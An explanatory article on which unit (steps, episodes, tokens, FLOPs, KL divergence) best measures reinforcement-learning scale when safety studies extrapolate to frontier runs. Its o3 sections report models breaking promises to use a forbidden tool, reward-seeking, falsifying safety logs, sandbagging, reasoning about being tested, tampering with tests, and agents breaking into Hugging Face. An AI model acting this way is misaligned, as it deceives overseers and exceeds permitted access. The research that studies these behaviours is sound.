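# Choosing the unit for measuring reinforcement-learning scale in safety studies

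## What can be counted in a reinforcement-learning run?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. The model writes an answer, which a program or another model scores. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers apply RL after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of current models' ability to reason at length and use tools comes from RL.

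RL can also teach a model unwanted behaviors, such as collecting reward without doing the task (reward hacking), misleading its users (deception) or telling them what they like to hear (sycophancy). Safety researchers therefore train models with RL and plot how often such a behavior appears against how much RL the model has had. Most of them can afford only small runs, but the models that worry them come from frontier runs, the RL runs that leading developers carry out on their most capable models. Applying results from small runs to frontier runs requires a unit for the amount of RL, and the five obvious candidates are optimizer steps, episodes, generated tokens, training FLOPs and KL divergence.

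The choice of unit can change the trend. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) measures how much RL training small models needed to reach 90% accuracy on logic puzzles as the proofs got deeper. On the puzzles with the richest logic, doubling the depth multiplied the training needed by about 6 when measured in steps and by nearly 9 when measured in FLOPs. These figures come from the same runs, and they differ because deeper puzzles have longer prompts and answers, which increase the FLOPs per step.

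### One RL step

In RL, the model is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt. The base policy is the model at the start of the run. It has usually had some fine-tuning already, so it is not always the raw pretrained model.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes RL on language models as a loop of three stages, called generation, assessment and training.

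Generation starts when the software draws a batch of prompts, say 128 problems. The policy generates several answers to each problem, say 8. The answers differ because the software picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the policy's probabilities. One complete attempt, ending in a reward, is an episode, which many papers call a rollout. The 8 episodes from one prompt form a group. At this stage one can count prompts, episodes and tokens.

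An episode can include many turns. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained models to sell to a buyer played by another model, and each episode is a whole negotiation of up to 12 rounds. *GRASP* (2026) trains a search agent that reads documents over up to 10 turns. Much of the text in such episodes comes from the buyer or the search engine. Both projects exclude that text from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, because otherwise the search agent might learn to imitate the documents it retrieves. "Generated tokens" therefore means the tokens that the policy writes, including its reasoning.

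Next comes assessment. For a math problem, a short program compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Where no such check exists, a trained reward model or a language model acting as judge supplies the score. The software then turns rewards into advantages, which measure how much better an episode did than its group or some other baseline. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm behind *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, the formula is:

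advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of the 8 answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, although its episodes take as much compute to generate as any others. Researchers can therefore also count the groups whose rewards differ, though few papers report that number.

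In the training stage, the software calculates which direction to move the weights so that tokens from episodes with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from episodes with a negative advantage become less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that GRPO normally gives every token in an episode the same advantage. The software then moves the weights slightly in the calculated direction, by an amount that depends on the learning rate, which the researcher sets. The updated policy then writes the next batch, and the loop repeats.

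So the candidate units are these:

- An optimizer step is one change to the model's weights. An RL step is one cycle of generating a batch of episodes and training on it, and it may contain several optimizer steps.
- An episode is one complete attempt at a task.
- Generated tokens are the pieces of text that the policy writes during training.
- Training FLOPs are the arithmetic operations spent on the run, for generating episodes as well as for updating weights.
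- KL divergence measures, in nats, how much the trained policy's output probabilities differ from the base policy's.

"Step" is the most confusing unit, because papers use it for both a full RL step, in which the model generates a batch of answers and trains on them, and a single optimizer step within it. According to Lambert, 1 to 4 gradient steps per batch is common. The logic-puzzle runs in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* generated answers to 384 prompts at a time, kept 256 prompts for training and split those into batches of 64, so each RL step contained four optimizer steps.

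A reader of *DeepSeek-R1* could overestimate the number of episodes sixteenfold by misunderstanding what counts as a step. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, *DeepSeek-R1* defines a training step as a single update of the policy. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, or 512 episodes, and there were 10,400 steps. But the software generated 8,192 episodes at a time and split them into 16 portions, one for each update. In the terms above, the run had 10,400 optimizer steps and only 650 RL steps. Multiplying 10,400 by 8,192 would give 85 million episodes instead of the true figure of 5.3 million.

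In some modern systems, the cycle of generating episodes and updating weights has no clear start or end. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, divided their processors into generators, which write episodes, and trainers, which update weights. In the arrangement they preferred, the generators run continuously. Whenever the trainers finish an update, the generators load the new weights and continue their unfinished episodes, so several successive versions of the policy may have written parts of one episode. Optimizer steps are still easy to count in this arrangement, but the number of RL steps depends on the convention used to record them.

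### Converting one unit into another

The conversion from steps to episodes is plain multiplication:

episodes = RL steps × prompts per step × episodes per prompt

Tabacof and Joglekar used 16 negotiation scenarios per step and ran 8 episodes for each, which came to 8,192 episodes after 64 steps. *GRASP* trained its search agent for 270 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 4 episodes per prompt, for a total of 69,120 episodes.

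The formula can also be used to check published numbers. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) gives 8 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt, with one optimizer update for every 64 episodes. A run of 300 steps should then contain 19,200 episodes, but the paper lists 25,600 for one run of that length and 32,000 for another. Perhaps the batch size changed, or the totals include episodes that were never used in an update. Either way, calculating episodes from the step count would put the same run at a different point on an episode axis than using the listed total.

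From episodes to tokens one needs the average length:

generated tokens = episodes × mean tokens per episode

The mean response length has to be taken over the whole run, because response length can change during training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer, and they jumped in length when DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Using the mean from the first hundred steps would have badly underestimated the total number of tokens.

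The last conversion brings in the size of the model:

training FLOPs ≈ 8 × active parameters × generated tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and the active ones are those used to process a given token. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, they can be a small share of the total. The 8 is the sum of 2 operations per active parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it. Generating a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter. Training on the token repeats that forward pass (2) and then works backward through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as many operations (4). Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, also get 8 for RL without a reference model.

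Some real runs take more than 8 operations per parameter and token, and others take fewer. Many recipes penalize the policy for drifting too far from a frozen copy of an earlier policy, the reference model. Measuring that drift takes another forward pass over every token, and both Shen and colleagues and *sGPO* (2026) then count 10 operations. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) also counts 10 for GRPO, but its extra pass recomputes the policy's own probabilities for tokens it has already written. This pass is useful because the programs that generate text and the programs that train on it compute slightly different probabilities. Two papers that both report 10 may therefore be counting different work, and a run with both passes would take 12.

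Other algorithms need more models. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older method from which GRPO descends, keeps four in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, a reward model, and a value model (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The value model, or critic, predicts the reward from a half-finished answer and also needs training. If all four are the same size, the compute terms in Besta and colleagues add up to about 20 operations per parameter per token.

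The simple formula also omits the computation used to read prompts, which is substantial for an agent that reads long documents. Shen and colleagues include prompt tokens in their counts. The formula also omits attention, the operation by which the model relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation per token as the text gets longer. The formulas in Besta and colleagues imply that, in a standard transformer whose internal representation of a token has 4,096 numbers, attention adds about 4% to the computation of a forward pass over 2,000 tokens and about 40% over 20,000.

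Discarded episodes pull the figure down, since they cost 2 to generate and nothing to train on. For this reason several papers, among them *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) and Tabacof and Joglekar, keep two token counts:

training FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated + 6 × parameters × tokens trained on

If the policy trains on everything it generates, generation is a quarter of the total. It was 89% in *Divergent Paths* (2026), which describes RL on an 8-billion-parameter agent. The software there dropped every group whose episodes all earned the same reward, and the count of generation tokens included prompts. The factor for a real run may therefore be anywhere from a little over 2 to about 20. A comparison between two runs is seldom off by that much, because the error cancels when both follow the same recipe.

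No version of the formula covers work outside the run. Lambert estimates that developing a training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few training runs. That work matters a great deal for a developer's budget, but a safety study can leave it out because the trial runs affect the finished model's behavior only through the settings they led to.

### Two invented runs

Two hypothetical runs show how much a comparison of scale can depend on the unit. Run A is an experiment that a university group might manage. Run B is much larger and does not describe any actual model. Both take one optimizer step per RL step, so "step" has only one meaning, and both train on every token the policy generates.

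| | Run A | Run B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 100 billion | 12.5 |
| Steps | 200 | 2,000 | 10 |
| Episodes per step | 128 × 8 = 1,024 | 512 × 16 = 8,192 | 8 |
| Mean tokens per episode | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Total episodes | 204,800 | 16.4 million | 80 |
| Total generated tokens | 410 million | 328 billion | 800 |
| Training FLOPs | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 × 10²³ | 10,000 |

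Run B had 10 times or 10,000 times as much RL as Run A, depending on the unit, and both figures are correct. It took 10 times as many steps. Its batches were 8 times as large, so it had 80 times as many episodes. Its episodes were 10 times as long, so it had 800 times as many tokens. Its model was 12.5 times as large, so it used 10,000 times as many FLOPs. If the researcher had counted the compute for a reference model in Run A but not in Run B, the FLOP ratio would fall to 8,000, which is a small error compared with the gap between 10 and 10,000.

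Choosing a unit therefore means deciding which of these factors increase training in the sense that matters for behavior. Someone who counts steps assumes that a batch eight times larger adds no training. Someone who counts FLOPs assumes that the same episode is 12.5 times as much training for a model with 12.5 times the parameters. Neither assumption is absurd or obviously true. Tabacof and Joglekar faced this problem on a small scale when they trained four sizes of model for equal numbers of optimizer steps. By their accounting, the largest, with 31 billion parameters, used about 13 times as many FLOPs per step as the smallest, and they warn that every comparison between sizes mixes the effect of size with the effect of compute.

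The table has no row for KL divergence because it can't be calculated from a run's settings, however many are listed. Suppose a researcher repeats Run A with the learning rate at zero. The policy still generates 204,800 episodes and the computers still perform 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, but the weights don't change, so the KL divergence from the base policy is exactly zero. With an ordinary learning rate, the divergence will be above zero by an amount that depends on the learning rate, the rewards, any penalty for drifting from the reference model, and how often the base policy already did what the reward favors.

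In the same negotiation experiment, Tabacof and Joglekar trained their 31-billion-parameter model twice, changing only the learning rate, which was three times as high in the second run. After 56 steps and the same number of episodes, the KL divergence was 0.027 in the first run and 0.437 in the second, about 16 times as high.

Steps, episodes, tokens and FLOPs are inputs to a run. KL divergence is an outcome, and computing it requires both of the policies being compared, or at least the probabilities they assign to the same text. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because tokens and FLOPs depend on episode length, which the policy partly determines, so their totals aren't known for certain until the run ends. Those totals can still be computed from a log file alone, but one cannot tell from them whether the policy changed.

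To compare Run A and Run B, a safety researcher needs a unit that meets two requirements. It must be measurable in both runs, even when one belongs to someone else who may have published little more than a step count. Equal amounts of it must also go with similar behavior rates, where the behavior rate is the share of test episodes that show the behavior being studied, such as reward hacking or sycophancy. Suppose the researcher repeats Run A with half as many prompts per step and twice as many steps. The step count doubles, but the total episodes, tokens and FLOPs stay the same if the answers keep their length. If the final policy hacks its reward as often as it did in the original run, the step count has failed as a unit for that behavior.

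## How is the size of frontier runs reported?

Developers seldom state the size of a frontier run in any of the five units. Those that keep their models' weights private usually compare the run with something else whose size they have not published either. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it said it had raised training compute for RL by another order of magnitude. In July 2025, xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with RL "at pretraining scale". OpenAI had not published the compute used for o3's predecessor, nor had xAI published the compute it used for pretraining, so outsiders can only estimate the FLOPs in either case.

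Open-weight developers, who let anyone download their models, more often give absolute figures. DeepSeek, for example, reported the number of steps and episodes for R1-Zero. For a later model, V3.2, it instead gave a relative figure, reporting that post-training, which includes other fine-tuning besides RL, cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

A larger and more recent example is Beam, an open-weight model with 23.4 billion active parameters. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's main RL run generated over 100 million episodes, about 19 times R1-Zero's 5.3 million, in four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. If every chip worked throughout, the run used about 7 million GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues, who use GPU-hours as their axis, tested their predictions at around 100,000.

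The size of this run relative to Beam's pretraining depends on whether one counts chip time or FLOPs. Reflection AI pretrained the model on 6,144 chips of the same type in just under four weeks, so the RL run took at least 1.7 times as much chip time. Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, assuming 6 per active parameter per token. Assuming 8 for RL, 100 million episodes averaging 20,000 tokens would take 3.7 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 11% of pretraining. If the episodes averaged 100,000 tokens, the share would be 56%. The two measures can differ this much because chips usually perform far fewer operations per second when generating text token by token than when pretraining. A developer's statement that RL took as much compute as pretraining can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which measure it used.

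To make the Beam model that people can download, Reflection AI trained one version for agentic work and another for alignment, then merged them by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the outputs of others. Anyone who tests the published weights is therefore testing a model that learned only in part from the 100-million-episode run.

OpenAI has disclosed even less about two runs that matter to safety researchers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four checkpoints from o3's RL but identifies them only by their order, from early to late. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions a run that the company had put on hold and describes it only as the company's largest planned run.

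| Run | What the developer disclosed | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 (2025) | Another order of magnitude of training compute | Relative compute |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | RL "at pretraining scale" | Share of pretraining compute |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 10,400 updates, 512 episodes each | Optimizer steps and episodes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Post-training above 10% of pretraining cost | Share of pretraining cost |
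| Beam (Reflection AI, 2026) | Over 100 million episodes; 10,500 chips for four weeks | Episodes and GPU time |
| o3 checkpoints (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) | Four checkpoints, early to late | Order |
| Run on hold in August 2026 (OpenAI) | "Largest planned" | Rank among OpenAI's own runs |

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied whether RL makes a model more reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the program or model that scores its answers. The researchers used checkpoints from a part of o3's training aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

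Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants, so a model that follows the developer's wishes acts the same as one that seeks the grader's reward. The researchers needed cases where the two conflicted. They avoided setting up the conflict in the prompt because a capable model may recognize such a prompt as a test. Instead, they changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, all written as though a certain claim were true.

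In the experiment on honesty, the team trained two copies of a checkpoint on different documents. In the first set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The second set swaps the two preferences. The swap is necessary because a model trained only on documents about the grader may generalize the grader's preference to everyone else, which happened in the team's early trials. The documents describe what each party rewards but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model has no behavior to copy.

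Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only with a restricted editing tool. To get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. In about 300 test episodes per condition, the researchers counted how often the model made the promise and then used the tool. The last column below is calculated from their rates. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between a rate and one minus that rate, a scale that keeps changes near 0% and 100% visible.

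| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed about the grader than the early checkpoint's did. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any documents, so believing that the grader rewards completion changed its behavior little, while the opposite belief removed most of the promise-breaking. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty bring honesty to mind whatever they say the grader rewards. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The gap was also small at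 the early checkpoint and large at the late one in another test, where the model had an incentive to falsify safety logs.

Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned copy. When the team repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so the true variation is probably larger, but it would have to be far larger to explain a gap of 78 points.

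The researchers ran the honesty tests on only the early and late checkpoints, but ran a broader test on all four checkpoints. It covered harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law that served as a control. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of six pairs, three style choices and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints against each of the other three authorities, with a posterior probability that rounds to 1. Pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. However, the increase in the grader's influence was small and uncertain on a set of ordinary programming exercises.

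The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, which might explain the trend by itself. When the researchers kept only the episodes in which the model correctly recalled a preference, the gap still grew, but on ten of the 14 tasks this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's episodes. A simpler version of the experiment, which stated the preferences in the prompt, did not reproduce the trend. For two of the three possible positions of the statement, the early checkpoint followed the grader more than the late one did. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the late checkpoint reasoning more about what the test was for. That is plausible, but it means the rising trend depends on the fine-tuning method.

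Other work on the same run supports their explanation. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined how often the model reasons about graders and oversight that the scenario does not mention, which the paper calls metagaming. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability tests. Explicit remarks that a scenario looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of episodes on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the capability tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming, because in the log-falsification test metagaming climbed steadily while reasoning length barely changed.

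More reasoning about graders did not always come with worse behavior. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no significant net change in misaligned actions over the run in a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers. The trend during the run also does not predict how the released o3 behaves, because safety training came in between. From the late checkpoint to the released model, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in the log-falsification test but rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in a test of whether the model deliberately underperforms.

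### Checkpoints in order

Højmark and colleagues plot their results against an axis labeled "RL step", but mark only the early and late checkpoints on it. In an appendix, they describe the four checkpoints as evenly spaced along the run, but give no step numbers and no count of episodes, tokens or FLOPs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that they studied "a portion of" o3's capabilities training, without saying how much. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says, without giving a number, that the checkpoints come from "a larger RL run from a bigger model".

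An outsider can still tell the direction of the trend from the order of the checkpoints. The checkpoints belong to one run, so differences in model size or algorithm between runs can't explain the trend. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced in steps, a reader can also see whether reward-seeking rose faster in one part of the interval than in another.

What the reader can't find out is how much more RL the late checkpoint had than the early one. Suppose the early checkpoint was saved at step *s* and each later one *d* steps after the last. The late checkpoint is then at step *s* + 3*d*, and the ratio between the two is

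late ÷ early = 1 + 3*d*/*s*

Even spacing is compatible with different ratios of training steps. If *s* and *d* are both 1,000, the late checkpoint had four times as many steps as the earlier one. If *s* is 9,000 and *d* is 1,000, it had only a third more.

This makes it impossible to extend the trend to a larger run. The gap in promise-breaking grew by about 3.5 in log-odds between the two checkpoints. Suppose it grows by the same amount each time the number of steps doubles. If the late checkpoint had four times as many steps as the early one, there were two doublings, and the gap grew by 1.7 per doubling. If it had one and a third times as many, there was less than half a doubling, and the gap grew by 8.4 per doubling. For a run with twice as many steps as the late checkpoint, the predicted gap is 5.9 in the first case and 12.6 in the second. The published results fit both predictions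 equally well, and publishing *s* and *d* would be enough to decide between them.

Points that are evenly spaced in one unit may not be evenly spaced in another. If o3's answers grew longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, then the last thousand steps used more tokens and FLOPs than the first thousand. A curve that rises in a straight line when plotted against steps would flatten out when plotted against tokens.

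The training tasks may also have changed between checkpoints. Reflection AI reports each checkpoint as a percentage of the run and adds what the model was training on at the time. Beam trained only on mathematics, science and competitive programming from 26% to 52% of the run, and only on software engineering from 52% to 65%. Harder software tasks were added at 83%. Checkpoints at 39% and 79% therefore differ in the subjects trained on as well as by 40% of the run. Researchers also can't ignore phases that seem irrelevant to what they are measuring. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 between 27% and 83% of the run, although it had not yet trained on any search tasks.

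There is no such timetable for o3. The model may have become more reward-seeking because it had more RL, or because later tasks had graders that were easier to satisfy without doing what the developer wanted. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that the kind of reward matters. They also tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained with RL on coding tasks that rewarded tampering with the tests. In one of the style tests, the grader's pull on that model averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. They note that the o3 trend comes from a single run.

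### The run that OpenAI put on hold

The relation between small and large runs began to matter in practice in August 2026. The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. While its largest planned RL run remained on hold, it was using smaller training runs and tests to study how its models behaved, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence of alignment.

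In the announcement, OpenAI does not give the size of the large run or the smaller ones in any unit, or explain how it matched one to the other. "Smaller" could mean fewer steps, fewer episodes, shorter tasks or a smaller model. OpenAI does give a figure for its new monitoring system, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored.

Some of the smaller runs' purposes may not require a close match to the planned run. Engineers can check that a monitor raises an alarm, or that a test environment is cut off from the internet, without knowing what fraction of the planned run they have completed, although a more capable model might later find a way around either. A close match matters more for evidence of alignment, because behavior may change with further training. A team that had tested o3 only at the early checkpoint would have seen promise-breaking shift by 16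 points depending on the model's beliefs about the grader, with no sign that the shift would reach 78. OpenAI would have needed a unit for comparing runs to know whether its smaller runs were as far from the planned one as that early checkpoint was from the later one.

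## Does compute put small and large runs on one scale?

Compute is the obvious unit for matching a small run to one as large as the run OpenAI put on hold. Researchers measure it in FLOPs or in GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run). A developer's budget limits compute directly, and compute accounts for design choices that the step count misses, such as batch size and judge size. Researchers have also used compute to forecast how well a model will perform later in an RL run. If such forecasts also held for safety behaviors, a team could train for a while, fit a curve and predict how often a behavior would occur in a larger run.

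### Forecasting the second half of a run

The largest public test of such forecasts comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on math problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and, every 100 steps, measured the model's pass rate on them, averaged over 16 attempts at each. They then fitted this curve:

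R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs around that midpoint.

The curve is a sigmoid when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. The fit for the longest run gave a ceiling of 0.645, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness parameter, B, of 1.70.

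The researchers usually left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. During that period, which is about one pass through the training problems, the reward rises quickly and almost linearly before it follows the fitted curve. They chose the cutoff by trial, finding that an earlier one added noise and a later one left too few points. For the longest run, the fitted ceiling was 0.645 whether the fit started at zero, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours.

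The cutoff matters more for safety studies. In most of these experiments, 1,500 GPU-hours came to about 1,000 steps of 768 episodes, or 768,000 episodes. Run A, the invented university experiment described earlier, has 204,800 episodes in total, so it would end about a quarter of the way through the stretch that Khatri and colleagues left out. A safety team with a run of that size would be extrapolating from early data of the kind excluded from these forecasts.

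The researchers tested the curve by fitting it to the early part of a run and comparing its predictions with later measurements. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, they fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000. For a series of shorter runs, they fitted up to 8,000 and extrapolated to 16,000. The later measurements lay close to the predicted curves.

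These tests were easier than a doubling of compute suggests, because little improvement was left to predict. According to its fitted curve, the longest run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. A prediction of no further improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would have been off by only about 5% of the total gain. The standard shorter run went from 90% to 97% of its total gain over its second half.

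The sigmoid clearly outperformed its main alternative, the power law that researchers normally fit to pretraining. A power law fitted to the same stretch of the longest run, from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that ceiling to 0.74, but the run actually leveled off near 0.65. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a sigmoid can locate a ceiling once the run is approaching it, but weaker evidence that anyone can forecast a steep rise from its earliest part, which is what a small safety run would require.

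The forecasts also depend on the recipe staying stable. The researchers' starting recipe, which resembled GRPO, broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit. ScaleRL is their name for the combination of settings that avoided this problem.

Even among stable runs, the same amount of compute can produce very different amounts of progress. The equation applies to one model and one set of training data at a time, and the fitted values change with the settings. The last column of this table is calculated from the published fits.

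| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | Midpoint C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Share of its own total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 79% |
| 8B model, larger batches | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 21% |
| 8B model, longer answers allowed | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 18% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 | 1.65 | 57% |

The standard run and the run with longer answers used the same model and the same type of chip. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard run was nearly finished, while the run with longer answers had barely begun to improve and would eventually perform better. Comparing their behavior rates at equal compute would mean comparing a late checkpoint with an early one.

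One could compare runs by dividing each run's compute by its midpoint. But one can fit the midpoint only after the run has gone far enough, and developers don't publish it for frontier runs.

### Forecasts on other benchmarks

Many runs end well before a ceiling comes into view. For these, researchers often use a simpler formula, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

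R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C ÷ C_ref)

Here b is the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the fitted line crosses the starting score. This log-linear law can't hold at arbitrarily high compute, since it has no upper limit and a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, compared the two laws on runs of a size that more laboratories can afford. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model twice, once on 48,000 math problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, by which point each run had used nearly twice the compute of the fitted part. They used five separate benchmarks, three in math, one in coding (LiveCodeBench) and one in planning (ACPBench), whereas Khatri and colleagues had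 fitted their curves to held-out problems from the training set.

Over the fitted range, the log-linear and sigmoid laws were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear line, while the run with added coding problems flattened on several benchmarks, as the sigmoid predicted. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of the five benchmarks, but less so for coding and planning.

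Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why both formulas fit. They model RL as a shift in probability among problem-solving strategies that the model already has. Over a narrow stretch of that shift, each formula stays close to the true curve, with an error that shrinks with the square of the stretch's width. If they are right, either formula should fit a short run closely, so a close fit there gives little reason to trust the formula further out. They say that longer forecasts need separate validation.

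In the same experiment, the forecast ceiling changed substantially with the unit used. Fitting the sigmoid to the math-and-coding run's LiveCodeBench scores against GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 48.5% and a midpoint of about 8,900 GPU-hours, well beyond the fitted range. Fitting the same scores against steps gave a ceiling of 38.0% and a midpoint at step 57. The GPU-hour fit implied that most of the model's improvement was still to come, while the step fit implied that it was nearly complete.

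The change of unit is only part of the explanation. GPU-hours per step increased as the answers grew longer, but log GPU-hours rose almost linearly with log steps. If the relationship were exactly linear, switching units would change B and C_mid but not the ceiling. For AIME 2024, a competition-math benchmark, the two ceilings were close, at 46.6% and 45.8%. The coding scores were noisier and showed no clear plateau, so a small departure from linearity was enough to move the ceiling by ten points. Safety behaviors that appear in only a few percent of episodes are likely to give noisy curves too.

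### What goes into the count

A GPU-hour measures how long a chip was reserved, so runs with the same number of GPU-hours can differ in hardware, model size and number of episodes. Khatri and colleagues cite 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL run, the same as for their own longest ScaleRL run. DeepSeek trained a far larger model on 5.3 million episodes, using H800 chips, which are older and slower than the GB200s used for ScaleRL. The ScaleRL run trained an 8B model on about 15 million episodes.

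Software also affects how many GPU-hours a run takes. Khatri and colleagues found that continuous generation, their preferred arrangement, used much less compute to reach about the same ceiling as an older arrangement that alternates between generating and training. They attribute this partly to chips spending less time idle and partly to the policy training on answers from more recent versions of itself. Only the second cause changes how the model learns. A GPU-hour axis mixes the two, so a team that only reduced idle time would appear to have found a faster way of training, and any behavior it tracked would appear to emerge earlier.

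FLOPs avoid the problem of idle chips, but researchers have to decide which operations to count. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts 6 operations per parameter and token, which covers training but not generation. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), a study of small networks that play games, counts both training and generation. Its totals also depend heavily on the algorithm. Each interaction with the game took two forward passes and one backward pass in the strategy game Dota 2, but nine forward and seven backward passes in a set of simpler video games, where the algorithm reused its data. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the second setup needs almost six times as much computation per interaction for a network of the same size.

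Counting 6 operations instead of 8 throughout a study only shifts the whole curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. Discarded episodes cause more trouble because their share can change during a run. Suppose the policy trains on everything it generates at first, but later on only a quarter, because most groups have become all correct or all incorrect. Total compute per parameter and generated token falls from 8 operations to 3.5, or 44% of its starting value, while training compute alone falls from 6 to 1.5, or 25%. Two researchers who applied these different counts to the same log file would draw curves of different shapes, and one might report that a behavior increases faster late in training while the other sees a steady rise.

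Graders raise a similar problem. Hilton and colleagues include the cost of running a game by treating it as an additional model. If N is the number of parameters in the policy, N_e the size of a model that would cost as much to run as the game does, and E the number of interactions, then

total cost ∝ (N + N_e) × E

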